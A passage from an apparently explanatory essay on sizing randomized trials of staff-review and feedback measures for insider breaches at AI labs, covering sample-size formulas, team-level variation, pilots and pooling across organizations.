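where a is the number of breaches per staff-month without the change being tested and b is the number with it. The 1.96 sets a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the expected difference if it is real. The sum a + b reflects random variation in the number of breaches. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, a small improvement requires a much larger trial than a big one.

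If feedback reduces minor breaches from 4 to 3 per 100 staff-months, then a is 0.04, b is 0.03, and the formula gives 7.84 × 0.07 / 0.0001, or about 5,500 staff-months per arm. That is roughly 460 people for a year with feedback and another 460 without it. The same people can also be used to compare full review with ordinary review. Testing whether full review works better when combined with feedback would take about four times as many people, if that extra benefit were the same size as the effect of feedback alone.

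Theft is too rare for a trial like this. If there is one theft per 1,000 staff-years and recording halves the rate, the formula (with rates per staff-year) gives about 47,000 staff-years per arm. A lab with 3,000 staff, half of them in each arm, would need about 31 years. The lab could instead measure how many simulated thefts by authorized testers its reviewers find, and how quickly. This would not show whether the review deters real thieves.

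Breaches may also not be independent. In the hospital email trial, unwarned employees who snooped again did so more than three times on average. Similarly, a few people who often skip approvals could have a large effect on a lab's results. The lab could reduce this problem by counting each person at most once a month.

Assigning whole teams adds another source of uncertainty, because some teams are more careful than others even before the trial. The number of teams needed is

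teams per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(a + b)/t + k²(a² + b²)] / (a − b)²

where t is the number of staff-months each team contributes. The new quantity, k, measures how much teams' underlying breach rates vary. It is their standard deviation divided by their average, so k = 0.5 means that a typical team's rate is about 50 percent above or below the average. The table shows the result for teams of ten followed for a year (t = 120).

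| Variation between teams (k) | Teams per arm | Staff-months per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 5,500 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 7,000 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 11,400 |

If breach rates differ considerably between teams, the trial would need 95 teams per arm, or 1,900 people in total. Following them for a second year would reduce this only to 72 teams per arm, and even an endless trial would need 49, because a longer trial doesn't reduce the differences between teams. Comparing each team with its own breach rate before the trial would help more, as long as careless teams tend to stay careless.

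A lab would first need a pilot to estimate these rates. In Washington, Yokum and colleagues ran a pilot with 325 officers who had cameras and 180 who didn't, and used it to work out how small an effect the full trial could detect. They concluded the full trial would have to last at least six months. An AI lab should probably plan for a year-long trial, so it can compare the first three months with the last three to see whether the effect fades.

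Organizations that run AI systems would usually have to work together to run a trial of the same size. A bank with 40 support specialists contributes 480 staff-months a year, so the trial would need about 23 such banks for a year, even if the banks did not differ from one another. A company that supplies chatbots to many banks could organize it.

The trial should also count the problems colleagues report and the suspicious accounts staff investigate, in case full review discourages this work.
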